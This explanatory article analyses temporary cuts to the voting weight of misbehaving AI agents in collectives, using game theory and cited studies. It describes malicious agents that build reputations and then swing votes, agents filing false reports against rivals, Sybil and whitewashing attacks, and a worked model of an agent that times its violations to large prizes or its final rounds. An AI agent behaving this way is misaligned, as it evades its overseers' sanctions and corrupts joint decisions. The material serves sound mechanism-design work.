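# Temporary loss of influence as a sanction in collectives of AI agents

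## What does it mean to take away an AI agent's influence for a time?

A collective of AI agents is a group of AI systems that make decisions together. Each agent is a program that runs on an AI model and can act without step-by-step instructions. It can answer a question, review another agent's work, report a breach of the rules or cast a vote. When an agent misbehaves, whoever runs the collective can expel it, or keep it but give its vote less weight for a set time.

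In the simplest setting, several language models answer the same question and a rule combines their answers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a case in which ten agents must find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents give (3, 1). If every agent has one vote, the right answer wins by seven to three. But many systems give more weight to agents with good records, and the malicious agents may have used earlier rounds to build such records. If each malicious agent has a weight of 5 and each honest agent a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 15 to 14.

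An agent's influence weight is a number that sets how much its vote, answer, review or report counts in a collective decision. The group adds up the weights of the agents that gave each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In ordinary voting, all weights are equal.

Models differ in accuracy and an equal vote ignores the difference, so designers have good reason to weight votes unequally. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives a formula for the best weights when each model's accuracy is known. With two possible answers, the weight is the natural logarithm of the model's odds of being right. A model that is right 90% of the time gets about 2.2, a model that is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, and a model that guesses at random gets zero. In practice, designers don't know the accuracies and estimate them from past work. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant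 Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every model a starting score of 0.5 and adjust it after each question according to how much the model contributed to a good or bad joint answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe an earlier system that replaced equal votes with votes weighted by reputation, but they propose a design whose evaluators all have equal influence.

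A suspension is a partial or total cut in influence weight that ends after a set number of rounds (T). If the collective in the circle example catches the three malicious agents and halves their weights for ten rounds, they have a combined weight of 7.5 against 14 on the next question, and the honest agents prevail. The three regain their old weights on the eleventh question.

### The settings of a suspension

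A collective has to decide what triggers a suspension. A wrong answer is weak evidence of misconduct, because honest models also make mistakes, and a report from another agent is only as reliable as the agent that files it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built three simulated environments in which language-model agents compete and can report one another. Under their simplest rule, any report permanently removed its target. In one set of runs, half of the agents came from a model with extra training on harmful material unrelated to the task, such as insecure code. These agents filed false reports against their rivals in two of the three environments, and the rule removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as the rest. A temporary suspension with the same trigger would fall on the same agents. Reporting is also a form of influence, so a collective can suspend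 an agent's right to report.

A sanction can reduce an agent's influence slightly or remove it entirely. It can also apply to only one kind of influence. Under the rules of *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for securing the long-term memory of language-model agents, an agent that repeatedly draws charges over its rejections of shared items loses the right to reject, but its endorsements keep their full weight. A narrow sanction like this suits the abuse of one power and lets the collective keep benefiting from the agent's other judgments.

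When a suspension's length, T, is counted in rounds, its severity depends on what is decided in those rounds. An agent suspended for ten rounds loses very little if the questions are trivial, but may lose a great deal if they include an important decision. An agent that can foresee which kind of questions are coming knows more about how severe the penalty for a violation will be than the designer did when choosing T.

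Sanctions also differ in how an agent regains its influence. In *PerMIT*, the lost right returns automatically after a cooldown. Under the credibility score of Ebrahimi and colleagues, the loss has no end date, and an agent regains weight only as its later answers earn reward. Each update multiplies the old score, so a 10% increase adds 0.01 to a score of 0.1 but 0.05 to a score of 0.5, and recovery from a very low score is slow. MiniRep combines a cooldown with recovery through later conduct.

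A time limit can also lead to harsher penalties instead of restoring an agent's influence. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, with a quarantine for those that seem to be malfunctioning. A quarantined agent has less voting weight until its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, repairs it. If the quarantine period ends before the repair, the agent faces a series of harsher penalties. An agent can know when its influence will return, whatever it does in the meantime, only if the sanction ends automatically on a set date.

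### How it differs from other penalties

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the available sanctions into three groups. It addresses collusion, meaning cooperation among agents that the rules forbid, but the grouping also works for other misconduct. The paper catalogues proposals and includes a few results from other people's experiments.

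The first group consists of penalties on reward or score, which are the closest equivalent to a fine. A learning agent that breaks a rule receives a negative reward. Some evidence suggests that this changes behaviour. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing agents colluded less as the penalty for charging above the market average rose. A designer sets the size of a fine directly, whereas the loss from a suspension depends on what the agent would have gained from its influence during the T rounds, which the designer may not know. A fined agent also keeps its full vote in the next decision.

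The second group is capability sanctions, in which the agent loses a communication channel, access to shared memory, or permission to call certain tools. Its vote on other agents' work may still count in full.

The third group of penalties restricts participation, and Idowu and colleagues propose three tiers. Under soft exclusion, the agent keeps working in a sandbox or probationary pool, with fewer partners and closer scrutiny. Hard exclusion removes it from the system for a fixed period or number of interactions. The human counterpart is debarment from public contracts, as when the World Bank barred the construction firm Colas Madagascar for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices. The third tier, permanent debarment, is for repeat or severe offenders. In all three groups, the penalty can increase with each further violation.

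This scheme has no separate entry for suspending influence weight. A partial cut is close to soft exclusion. A total cut for a fixed term is close to hard exclusion, except that the agent still sees the questions, submits answers and talks to the others. This is an advantage because the collective can keep observing the agent's conduct and base the agent's return on it, which would be impossible if the agent were shut out.

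If agents debate before they vote, an agent that has lost only its vote can still talk a neighbour whose vote has full weight into the wrong answer. Language models are open to persuasion, which Ebrahimi and colleagues give as one reason why a few hostile agents can corrupt a whole group's answer.

### Deterrence and containment

A suspension can do good in two ways, and Johnson builds the protocol's sanctions around the difference. Deterrence prevents violations because agents expect the penalty to outweigh the gain. Containment limits the harm an agent can do while its weight is low, whether or not it changes its conduct. Deterrence requires an agent or operator that knows about the penalty and takes it into account. Many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know it in the next. Containment still works on such an agent because the system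 enforces the cut in weight.

Experiments that show a benefit from cutting an agent's weight often show only that doing so contains the harm. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran teams of five models in which three had instructions to insert subtle errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, teams of the model Qwen2.5 with random communication links answered 65% correctly when the coordinating model ignored credibility scores and 75.5% when it used them. The three hostile agents kept their instructions throughout, and no agent saw the contribution scores behind the adjustments. The improvement came from giving bad answers less weight. The experiment did not test whether an agent that knew of the penalty would have behaved better. Johnson's own simulation, with 100 agents of seven behavioural types, did not test this either, because the graduated sanctions were never applied.

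A suspension deters a violation if the agent expects to lose more from the suspension than it gains from the violation. The gain from a single violation is the prize (g). The loss depends on the value of influence (v), which is what full influence weight is worth to the agent per round, added up over the rounds it expects to lose. Two other quantities reduce the expected loss. The detection probability (p) is the chance that someone notices the violation and the collective sanctions it. The discount factor (δ) is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. At 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Feldman and Chuang point out in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* that δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round at all, so an agent that expects its operator to retire it tomorrow has little to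 fear from a suspension that starts then.

Many collectives base an agent's influence weight on a reputation score, a number that summarises the agent's past conduct and changes with each new observation. The score is attached to an identity, and identities can be easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by running many identities that pass for separate agents. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analysed this problem in peer-to-peer networks. In whitewashing, an agent drops an identity with a damaged reputation and returns under a new one. *Internet 3.0* (2025), a proposal for ranking agents on an open network, partly addresses these problems by giving new identities little influence at first and more over several periods, so an agent that starts over has to wait to build influence. The problem is worse with software than with people because an operator can copy or slightly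 alter an agent and present the result as a different one.

### Weight is not the same as power

A cut in weight may not reduce an agent's ability to change decisions. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) describes a 1788 pamphlet by Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, against the fallacy of equating a bloc's voting power with its size. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) models voting power formally. A group of voters wins if its combined weight reaches a quota, and a voter has power to the extent that its presence turns losing groups into winning ones.

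If three agents with weights 4, 3 and 2 vote yes or no by majority, a proposal needs 5 of the total weight of 9 to pass. Any two agents can pass it, and no agent can do so alone, so the three have equal power despite their different weights.

Now the first agent commits a violation. If the collective halves its weight to 2, the total falls to 7 and a majority is 4. Any two agents still win, so the penalty changes nothing. If the collective cuts the weight to 0, the total is 5 and a majority is 3. The agent with weight 3 then decides every question alone, and the agent with weight 2, which did nothing wrong, loses all its power along with the offender.

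The result also depends on whether the collective recalculates the quota. The table shows each agent's share of power on the Banzhaf index, a standard measure. An agent's share is the number of winning groups that would lose without it, divided by the sum of these numbers for all agents.

| Weights | Quota | Who can pass a proposal | Shares of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 5 | any two agents | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
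| 2, 3, 2 | 4 (recalculated) | any two agents | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 2 | 5 (unchanged) | the second agent with either other | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 3 (recalculated) | the second agent alone | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 5 (unchanged) | the second and third together | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

If the quota stays at 5, halving the offender's weight reduces its power, but the innocent third agent loses just as much. Cutting the weight to zero under the same quota gives the most sensible outcome of the four, but the two remaining agents must then agree on everything.

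The voting rule matters as well. If the agents choose among several answers and the one with the highest tally wins, halving the first agent's weight from 4 to 2 does change the result when all three disagree. Its answer used to win, but now the answer of the agent with weight 3 wins.

These distortions are mostly a problem for small panels. The geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1952 that as the number of voters grows and each weight becomes small relative to the total, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights. Felsenthal and Machover note that his proof was faulty but the result holds in a wide range of cases. Martin's complaint was unfounded, since the power of the thirteen state blocs would have been almost exactly proportional to their size. Halving an agent's weight will roughly halve its power in a collective of hundreds of agents with similar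 weights, but the designer of a panel of three or five models has to work out which groups can win a vote before and after the cut.

An agent that can do the same calculation, or learn its result from experience, may find that it loses almost nothing by committing some violations. It could also notice that prizes vary from round to round, and that a suspension matters less just before a run of unimportant decisions. Such an agent might comply on ninety-nine questions, cheat on the hundredth, lose its influence for T rounds and then resume with full weight. This would be a timed violation, one that an otherwise compliant agent commits when the prize is large or the penalty is small. This possibility raises the question of whether the threat of a temporary loss of influence prevents violations or moves them to times that suit the agent better.

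## How long must the loss last to deter a violation?

The prize (g), the value of influence (v), the detection probability (p) and the discount factor (δ) determine how long a suspension must last. The simplest case is a total suspension, which cuts the agent's weight to zero for the T rounds after the violation.

The first suspended round costs the agent v, but the loss comes one round from now, so the agent counts it as δv. The second costs δ²v, and so on up to δ^T·v for the last. The sum of this series is v·δ(1−δ^T)/(1−δ). The agent bears the loss only if someone catches it, so the expected loss is p times that sum. Compliance pays when

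g ≤ p·v·δ(1−δ^T)/(1−δ)

The same threshold applies to an agent that would cheat in every round it could, as long as the prize, the detection probability and the value of influence stay constant. If an agent loses more than it gains from one violation, it also loses more than it gains from repeated violations.

With δ = 0.95, p = 0.5 and v = 1, the right-hand side is 9.5 × (1 − 0.95^T). A suspension of seven rounds gives an expected loss of 2.87 and one of eight rounds gives 3.20, so deterring a violation with a prize of 3 takes at least eight rounds. If the suspension takes away only half the value of influence, it takes at least 20 rounds. Even permanent removal does not deter a violation with a prize above 9.5.

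The table gives the largest prize that each length of suspension deters, with δ = 0.95 and v = 1.

| Length (T) | Half of v lost, p = 0.5 | All of v lost, p = 0.5 | All of v lost, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 2.15 | 4.30 |
| 8 | 1.60 | 3.20 | 6.40 |
| 20 | 3.05 | 6.09 | 12.19 |
| 40 | 4.14 | 8.28 | 16.56 |
| permanent | 4.75 | 9.50 | 19.00 |

Halving an agent's weight does not always halve the value of its influence. If halving the weight leaves the agent's power unchanged, as in the panel with weights 4, 3 and 2, the agent loses nothing per round and no value of T deters it.

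### Longer terms and better detection

Each round of a suspension adds less deterrence than the one before, because the agent discounts it more. With p = 0.5, the first round adds 0.48 to the expected loss, the twentieth adds 0.18 and the sixtieth adds 0.02. A suspension of 14 rounds gives more than half the deterrence of permanent removal, and one of 45 rounds gives 90%.

Raising the detection probability p has no such diminishing return. Doubling p doubles the expected loss, whereas doubling T multiplies it by 1 + δ^T, which is always less than 2. Going from 8 rounds to 16 raises the loss by two thirds, and going from 20 to 40 raises it by about a third. The difference matters most for large prizes. Deterring a violation with a prize of 9 takes a suspension of 58 rounds if the collective catches half of all violations, but only 13 if it catches every one. For a prize of 12, no suspension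 is long enough at p = 0.5, but 20 rounds are enough at p = 1. A collective that already catches nearly every violation can gain little more this way, and one that raises p by acting on weaker evidence will also suspend more innocent agents.

The agent's patience, δ, limits how large a prize removal can deter. At δ = 0.8, even permanent removal deters only prizes up to 2, so no length of removal deters the prize of 3. At δ = 0.99 the limit rises to 49.5, but the prize of 3 still requires seven rounds, one fewer than in the earlier example. Misjudging δ may therefore be harmless when prizes are small but badly mislead a designer when they are large.

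### From permanent to limited punishment

The formula assumes that the collective applies the penalty. Economists who study repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round, ask when players would punish of their own accord. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. A subgame-perfect equilibrium meets this condition after every possible history, including one in which a player has just cheated, so no single player gains by backing out of a punishment when the time comes.

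The simplest punishment is permanent. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971), players cooperate until someone deviates, then play the one-shot equilibrium forever. If they are patient enough, this sustains any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-shot equilibrium. The lecture notes *Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 3 for defecting alone. Defecting gains a player 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so permanent punishment deters it if δ is at least 0.5. The formula gives the same answer with g, v and p all equal to 1.

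A limited punishment deters defection only if players are slightly more patient than they need to be under permanent punishment. If both players defect for three rounds and then resume cooperation, δ must be at least about 0.54. If they defect for two rounds, it must be at least about 0.62. One round is never enough here, because the loss only equals the gain and comes later. Most of the deterrent effect of permanent punishment therefore comes from its first few rounds.

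*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a much more general result with finite punishments. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to, however well the player responds. Sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. The basic model assumes that the game has no known end and that every player sees what the others did.

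With two players, each holds the other to its minimax payoff for a set number of rounds after a deviation, and then both return to cooperation. Deviating during the punishment restarts it. This does not carry over to larger groups, where the players may be unable to hold everyone to their minimax payoffs at once. The group instead punishes only the offender, for long enough to cancel its gain, and then gives the others a small permanent bonus for carrying out the punishment.

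The bonus addresses a problem that longer penalties cannot solve, which is that punishing can hurt the punisher more than the offender. If the group threatens reluctant punishers with a longer punishment, and anyone who refuses to impose that one with a longer one still, the threats eventually stop working because agents discount future losses. As Fudenberg and Maskin put it, under discounting "arbitrarily long punishments are not arbitrarily severe".

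A bonus is possible only if the group can reward some members without rewarding all of them equally. Fudenberg and Maskin assume a technical version of this condition, called full dimensionality. They give an example without it, in which three players always receive identical payoffs, so any punishment of one falls on all three. The average payoff then cannot fall below 1/4 in any equilibrium of the repeated game, although harsher punishments would be possible if the payoffs were separate. A collective of AI agents has a similar problem if its operator trains or rewards every agent only on the quality of the joint answer, because suspending a capable agent then hurts the other agents as much as the offender.

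The collective could reward the agents that reported an offender or voted to suspend it by dividing the offender's weight among them. But this gives agents a reason to accuse rivals, and some agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations filed false reports even without such a reward.

The theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation, but it does not imply that they will. Everyone defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, because it repeats the equilibrium of the one-shot game. A published rule that fixes T in advance may help agents settle on the cooperative equilibrium.

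### Short and harsh penalties

Permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium is often milder than the worst punishment that players could credibly threaten. In *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986), Dilip Abreu studied firms that collude by restricting output, and looked for the most severe credible penalty that treats all firms alike. That penalty has two phases, often called stick and carrot. First, all firms produce so much that they make heavy losses. Then they return to the most profitable level of collusion that the threat can support. According to the passages reproduced in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), this penalty is more severe than permanent reversion, even though cooperation resumes.

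Ray gives an example, due to Abreu, in which two firms each choose low, medium or high output. Each earns 10 per round if both choose low. A firm that cheats by choosing medium earns 15 in that round, and each firm earns 7 in the one-shot equilibrium.

- With permanent reversion to 7, collusion requires δ to be at least 5/8, or 0.625.
- With one round in which both firms choose high and lose 15, followed by a return to 10, it requires only 3/5, or 0.6.
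- With a penalty aimed at the offender, it requires 4/7, or about 0.57. The offender loses 4 in the first round while the other firm earns 5, and from then on the offender earns 3 per round and the other firm 15.

The one-round penalty outperforms the permanent one because the loss comes early, before discounting shrinks it. The firms accept the bad round because refusing would restart the punishment and postpone the return to 10. The prospect of restoration therefore helps make the penalty enforceable.

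A suspension can reproduce this only in part, because an agent's weight cannot fall below zero and so the agent can lose at most v in one round. With δ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, a one-round penalty would have to take away 6.3 times v to deter a prize of 3, so the collective would have to add a fine or confiscate a deposit. An agent with no other way to keep its influence should still accept this penalty, since the future influence it would save is worth 19 times v. If loss of weight is the only sanction, the designer has to make the suspension longer instead.

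Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, extended the analysis to repeated games in general. A penal code assigns a punishment to each player, and an optimal one uses the worst equilibrium for that player. Abreu proved that, for strategies without randomisation, any outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can sustain can also be sustained with one fixed punishment per player, applied after any deviation by that player. Players therefore have no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". A game with n players needs only n + 1 plans, one for normal play and one for punishing each player.

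Under this approach, every offence would carry the same suspension length T, long enough to deter the most profitable violation the collective hopes to prevent. Such severity does no harm in Abreu's model because nobody deviates, so the punishment is never used. In a real collective, suspending an innocent or useful agent does more harm as T grows, which is a reason to keep suspensions for small offences short.

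Under Abreu's code, misconduct during the punishment also restarts it. Such a rule is useful because a suspended agent may still be able to mislead others in debate, but it deters less early in the suspension. With the same values as before, an agent that offends in the last round of an eight-round suspension and complies afterwards loses an expected 3.20 from the restart. If it offends in the first round instead, the restart delays its return by only one round, and it loses 0.33. A collective that relies on restarts should therefore watch a suspended agent most closely at the beginning.

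### Will the collective carry out the threat?

Ray also has an example in which punishing takes more patience than complying. Two players earn 2 each per round, and either can get 3 by cheating. The penalty, two rounds in which both earn nothing, is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.37. But a player can earn 1 by deviating during the punishment, and both will carry it out only if δ is at least 0.71. Between these values, the penalty is large enough to deter cheating, but the threat fails because the players have no reason to believe it will be carried out.

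Subgame perfection rules out threats that a single player would abandon, but not punishments that all the players would agree to drop. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this undermines many of the equilibria in the folk theorem. If a punishment also hurts the innocent party, that party may propose to overlook the offence and resume cooperation, and the offender will gladly agree. A player who foresees this has little to fear from cheating. Players who believe that cooperation works can hardly also believe that one past offence must end it.

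A collective is tempted to pardon a suspended agent early when it needs that agent. Deterring a violation with a prize of 3 takes a suspension of 8 rounds, but if the agent expects a pardon after 4, its expected loss is only 1.76. A chance of an immediate pardon weakens deterrence just as a lower detection probability does. If the agent expects the collective to waive half of all suspensions, the necessary term rises from 8 rounds to 20, and a longer term may make a pardon more tempting.

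Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where all of them would rather switch to another part of the same agreement. They show that cooperation between two patient players meets this condition if each player faces a punishment that leaves it worse off than cooperation would, even when it plays its best response, and leaves the other player at least as well off.

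In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. After an offence, the offender has to cooperate for a round while the victim defects. The offender gets 3 and then −1, a total of 2 instead of the 4 it would have got from two rounds of mutual cooperation. The victim gets 3 during the punishment, so it has no reason to cut it short. One round of punishment is enough for very patient players.

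In other games, such agreements can sustain fewer outcomes. Two firms that compete on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it, whereas the ordinary folk theorem allows far more unequal splits. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, the players can sustain nothing better than the one-shot equilibrium, because no punishment can keep one player's payoff low and the other's high.

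Whether the other agents will want to enforce a suspension in full depends on what they gain or lose by it. If they compete for influence, the offender's absence raises their share, so they will want the offender to serve the full term. If they care about the accuracy of the joint answer, losing a good model hurts them, which gives them a reason to end the suspension early. The offender is then safest from punishment when it is the most accurate member of a small panel, where a weighting rule based on accuracy also gives it the most power to do harm.

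### Replies to the renegotiation argument

Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit groups of three or more, because a coalition could renegotiate without the rest. In *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) study settings in which many players can punish someone who cheats one partner. They find that the possibility of renegotiation does not limit enforcement if everyone can observe what happened. This is encouraging for collectives that keep a public log, but it applies better to agents that each deal with the offender separately than to a panel that decides as one body.

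Another objection is that renegotiation requires trust, which the offender has just damaged. *Reneging and Renegotiation* models players who distrust the promises of anyone who cheated early in the game. In some games, this assumption allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach, and in others it rules out efficient outcomes even among very patient players. The objection is weaker for AI agents if the operator can repair the offender and show that it has changed, because the others might then have good reason to believe its promises.

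Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Geir Asheim in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement, even after agreeing to change it. Agreeing to a pardon is then risky, because the other player can pretend to agree, cheat, and invoke the original agreement before anyone retaliates. *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) assumes equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a punishment only by pointing to another workable agreement that would never leave anyone as badly off. If every workable agreement needs a threat as severe as this one, the offender has no claim to leniency.

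Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, require that a norm withstand proposals to replace it as well as deter violations. A group can meet this requirement by responding to a proposed pardon in a way that harms the proposer and rewards whoever refused. But the same protection can preserve bad rules, and they find that such norms may remain inefficient even when agents can constantly challenge them. A loss period T that is far too long could therefore survive.

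Experiments with people give mixed results on whether talking between the stages of a game helps cooperation. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had subjects play a game in which cooperation was an equilibrium if they expected cheating to be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages, and the chance to renegotiate increased collusion, contrary to some theoretical predictions. *Credible communication and cooperation* reports that, in another two-stage game, messages sent before play did significantly less for cooperation when subjects could also talk between the stages. Both experiments varied subjects' opportunities to talk, and neither involved a loss of voting weight.

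All of these theories concern agreements without an outside enforcer, but a collective can address the problem more directly with a program that cuts an agent's weight and restores it after T rounds, as PerMIT does with the right to reject. The other agents then cannot bargain the penalty away. Whoever can override the program could still end the penalty early, and an operator that needs its best model back for an important decision has the same reason to relent as the players in Farrell and Maskin's games.

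### Other ways to set the length

A collective can tie the length of a penalty to its effect on the offender instead of announcing a fixed number of rounds. *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2014) describes a learning agent for two-player games that can punish a partner for departing from a joint plan. The punishment continues until the partner's payoff is a set margin below what it would have been without the offence, so a larger gain brings a longer penalty. The agent also ignores deviations that do it little harm, which can prevent cycles of needless retaliation. This rule removes the need to choose T in advance, but it requires an estimate of what the offender gained. That is easier to estimate in a game with known payoffs than in a collective where the gain may be a favour to the offender's operator.

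In work on revision games, the length of the punishment depends on the time left. Players prepare their actions before a deadline and can revise them at random moments, but only the actions in force at the deadline count, as in online auctions or orders placed before a stock market opens. Earlier strategies for these games punished any deviation until the deadline. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a limited retaliation in which both players defect for a fraction k of the remaining time and then return to the cooperative plan. If k is one third, a deviation with 30 minutes left brings 10 minutes of retaliation, and one with 3 minutes left brings 1 minute.

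The condition for compliance again compares a gain with a loss, but here both depend on when the last opportunity to revise arrives. A player profits from deviating only if no further opportunity arrives before the deadline. It suffers from the retaliation only if the last opportunity falls within the retaliation period, because defection then becomes final. Hao and colleagues prove that the strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if the expected gain never exceeds the expected loss during the game.

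They then simulated a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous range of cooperation, in which players made mistakes at 2%, 10% or 30% of their opportunities to revise. The payoff from limited retaliation stayed fairly steady as games grew longer, while the payoff from punishing until the deadline fell sharply. Of the three values of k they tried, the mildest, 0.33, did best at every error rate. Without errors, punishing until the deadline is better in theory because it is the stronger threat. The simulated players followed fixed strategies and strayed only by accident, so the results measure the benefit of forgiving mistakes, but not whether a player looking for an advantage would have deviated more often under the milder penalty.

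The cooperative plan also has to require less cooperation as the deadline approaches, because the punishment lasts for a fraction of the remaining time and so becomes shorter. In the simulated prisoner's dilemma, players start with full cooperation and then cooperate less and less. At the end no time remains for retaliation, so Hao and colleagues can complete the plan only by relaxing the condition slightly or by using the harsher strategy for the last moments.

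## When does a fixed term lead an agent to time its violations?

If the prize for a violation is the same in every round, an agent either always gains by violating or never does. If prizes vary, an agent that knows how long a suspension lasts can compare each prize with what it would lose while suspended. It violates when the prize is larger and complies the rest of the time.

### A model with small and large prizes

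Suppose an agent in good standing learns the size of the prize at the start of each round and then decides whether to violate. Either way, it receives v from its influence in that round. Let V be the value of good standing, meaning everything the agent expects to gain from now on, with later rounds discounted.

If the agent complies, it starts the next round in good standing, which is worth δV now. If it violates, it gains g, but with probability p it spends the next T rounds without influence. It then regains good standing T + 1 rounds from now, which is worth only δ^(T+1)·V. The expected loss from a violation is therefore

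g* = pδ(1−δ^T)V

and the agent violates whenever g is greater than g*. The value of good standing depends in turn on how much the agent expects to gain from violations:

(1−δ)V = v + E[max(g−g*, 0)]

The last term is the average gain per round from violations after subtracting the loss from the sanction. Rounds in which the agent complies count as zero. If no prize exceeds g*, the term is zero, V = v/(1−δ), and g* is the same threshold as for a constant prize.

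Suppose δ = 0.95, p = 0.5, v = 1 and T = 5, and the prize is 1 in 90% of rounds and 5 in the other 10%. Then pδ(1−δ^T) is about 0.107. If g* lies between the two prizes, only violations for the large prize are profitable, so 0.05V = 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 0.107V). This gives V ≈ 24.7 and g* ≈ 2.65, which does lie between 1 and 5. The agent therefore commits a violation only when the prize is 5, and does so whenever it can.

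While in good standing, the agent violates in one round out of ten, and the collective catches half of these violations. On average, it spends 20 rounds in good standing and then 5 without influence, so it is suspended a fifth of the time. Good standing would be worth 20 if the agent always complied. Timing its violations raises that value by 23%, even after accounting for the suspensions.

With a constant prize, a five-round suspension deters violations worth up to 2.15. The threshold is higher when prizes vary, because an agent that plans to exploit its good standing later has more to lose from a suspension. It would take a prize of 2.5 if every prize were 2.5, but it refuses one if a suspension might make it miss a prize of 5.

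The table shows what happens at other lengths.

| Length (T) | Price of a violation (g*) | Small violations per 100 rounds | Large violations per 100 rounds | Total prizes taken per 100 rounds | Share of rounds suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 140 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 60 | 6.7 | 93 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0 | 9.1 | 45 | 9% |
| 5 | 2.65 | 0 | 8.0 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 4.14 | 0 | 6.7 | 33 | 33% |
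| 14 | 4.91 | 0 | 5.9 | 29 | 41% |
| 15 | 5.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Lengthening the suspension from one round to two ends the small violations but increases the large ones from 6.7 to 9.1 per 100 rounds. The agent is no longer suspended for small violations, so it is more often able to commit a large one.

For any suspension length from 2 to 14 rounds, the agent makes exactly the same choices. Longer suspensions in this range make large violations rarer only through containment, because the agent spends more time suspended. At 15 rounds, the loss from a suspension exceeds 5 and violations stop. A designer who tried 5, 10 and 14 rounds would see the agent suspended more of the time but still taking large prizes whenever it could, and might conclude that longer suspensions don't deter, even though one more round would have stopped the violations.

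If harm grows with the prize, counting violations also exaggerates how much harm a short suspension prevents. At T = 5, violations fall by 92% compared with no penalty, but the agent still collects 29% of the total value of the prizes.

The model assumes that the agent knows all the quantities and maximises its total gain. It also assumes that large violations are no easier to detect than small ones. In practice they often are easier to detect, which helps the designer.

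### Is a large temptation worth deterring?

A large prize can require a suspension so long that the designer is better off tolerating the violation. *Optimal Exclusion* (Monnet and Quintin, 2018) studies this choice in a model of credit. Investors borrow each period to fund a project. Some default because the project failed, and others because they choose not to pay. Defaulting has a personal downside, such as shame, that varies from period to period, so the temptation to default varies too. A planner decides how long defaulters must stay out of the market.

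If the cost can be either low or high, the planner can make exclusion long enough to deter deliberate default in both cases, deter it only when the cost is high, or not use exclusion at all. When the two costs differ slightly, a longer exclusion is optimal because a slightly longer term still deters everyone. As the difference grows, the planner may deter default only when the cost is high, and then has no reason to exclude anyone for longer than that requires. The best length eventually falls to zero, because the high cost deters default by itself and exclusion cannot deter it when the cost is low.

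For the two prizes, this reasoning favours a suspension of either 2 rounds or 15, because any length in between keeps the agent out for more than 2 rounds without changing its choices. In the credit model, however, all borrowers face the same temptations, so excluding a defaulter does not make the remaining borrowers any safer. A collective with one calculating agent among honest ones does benefit from that agent's absence, so a suspension of 10 rounds may still be better than one of 2. The credit model is a closer comparison for a collective whose members are all copies of the same AI model.

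### Other good moments to violate

Suppose an agent knows when its work will end, and the prize is again a constant 1, with the same δ, p and v and a five-round suspension. In the final round, the agent has no future influence to lose, so it violates. With two rounds left, it would lose the last round's influence and prize if caught, worth 2 in total. Discounted and multiplied by the detection probability, this gives an expected loss of 0.95, which is less than the prize of 1, so the agent violates again. With three rounds left, the expected loss is 1.40 and the agent complies, as it does in every earlier round.

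In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, standard theory predicts that cooperation fails from the start. The players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so nothing they do in the round before can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Here the reasoning stops after two rounds because a rule removes influence that is valuable in every round, whatever the other agents do.

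Variable prizes lengthen the final period in which suspension fails to deter some violations. The 15-round suspension that deters both prizes in an endless game stops deterring the large one when eleven rounds remain, although the agent still refuses the small one until the last round. Hiding the final date helps because the agent must then treat every round as if more may follow. If the agent will know the date anyway, the collective needs a penalty that it can still collect afterwards, such as a deposit.

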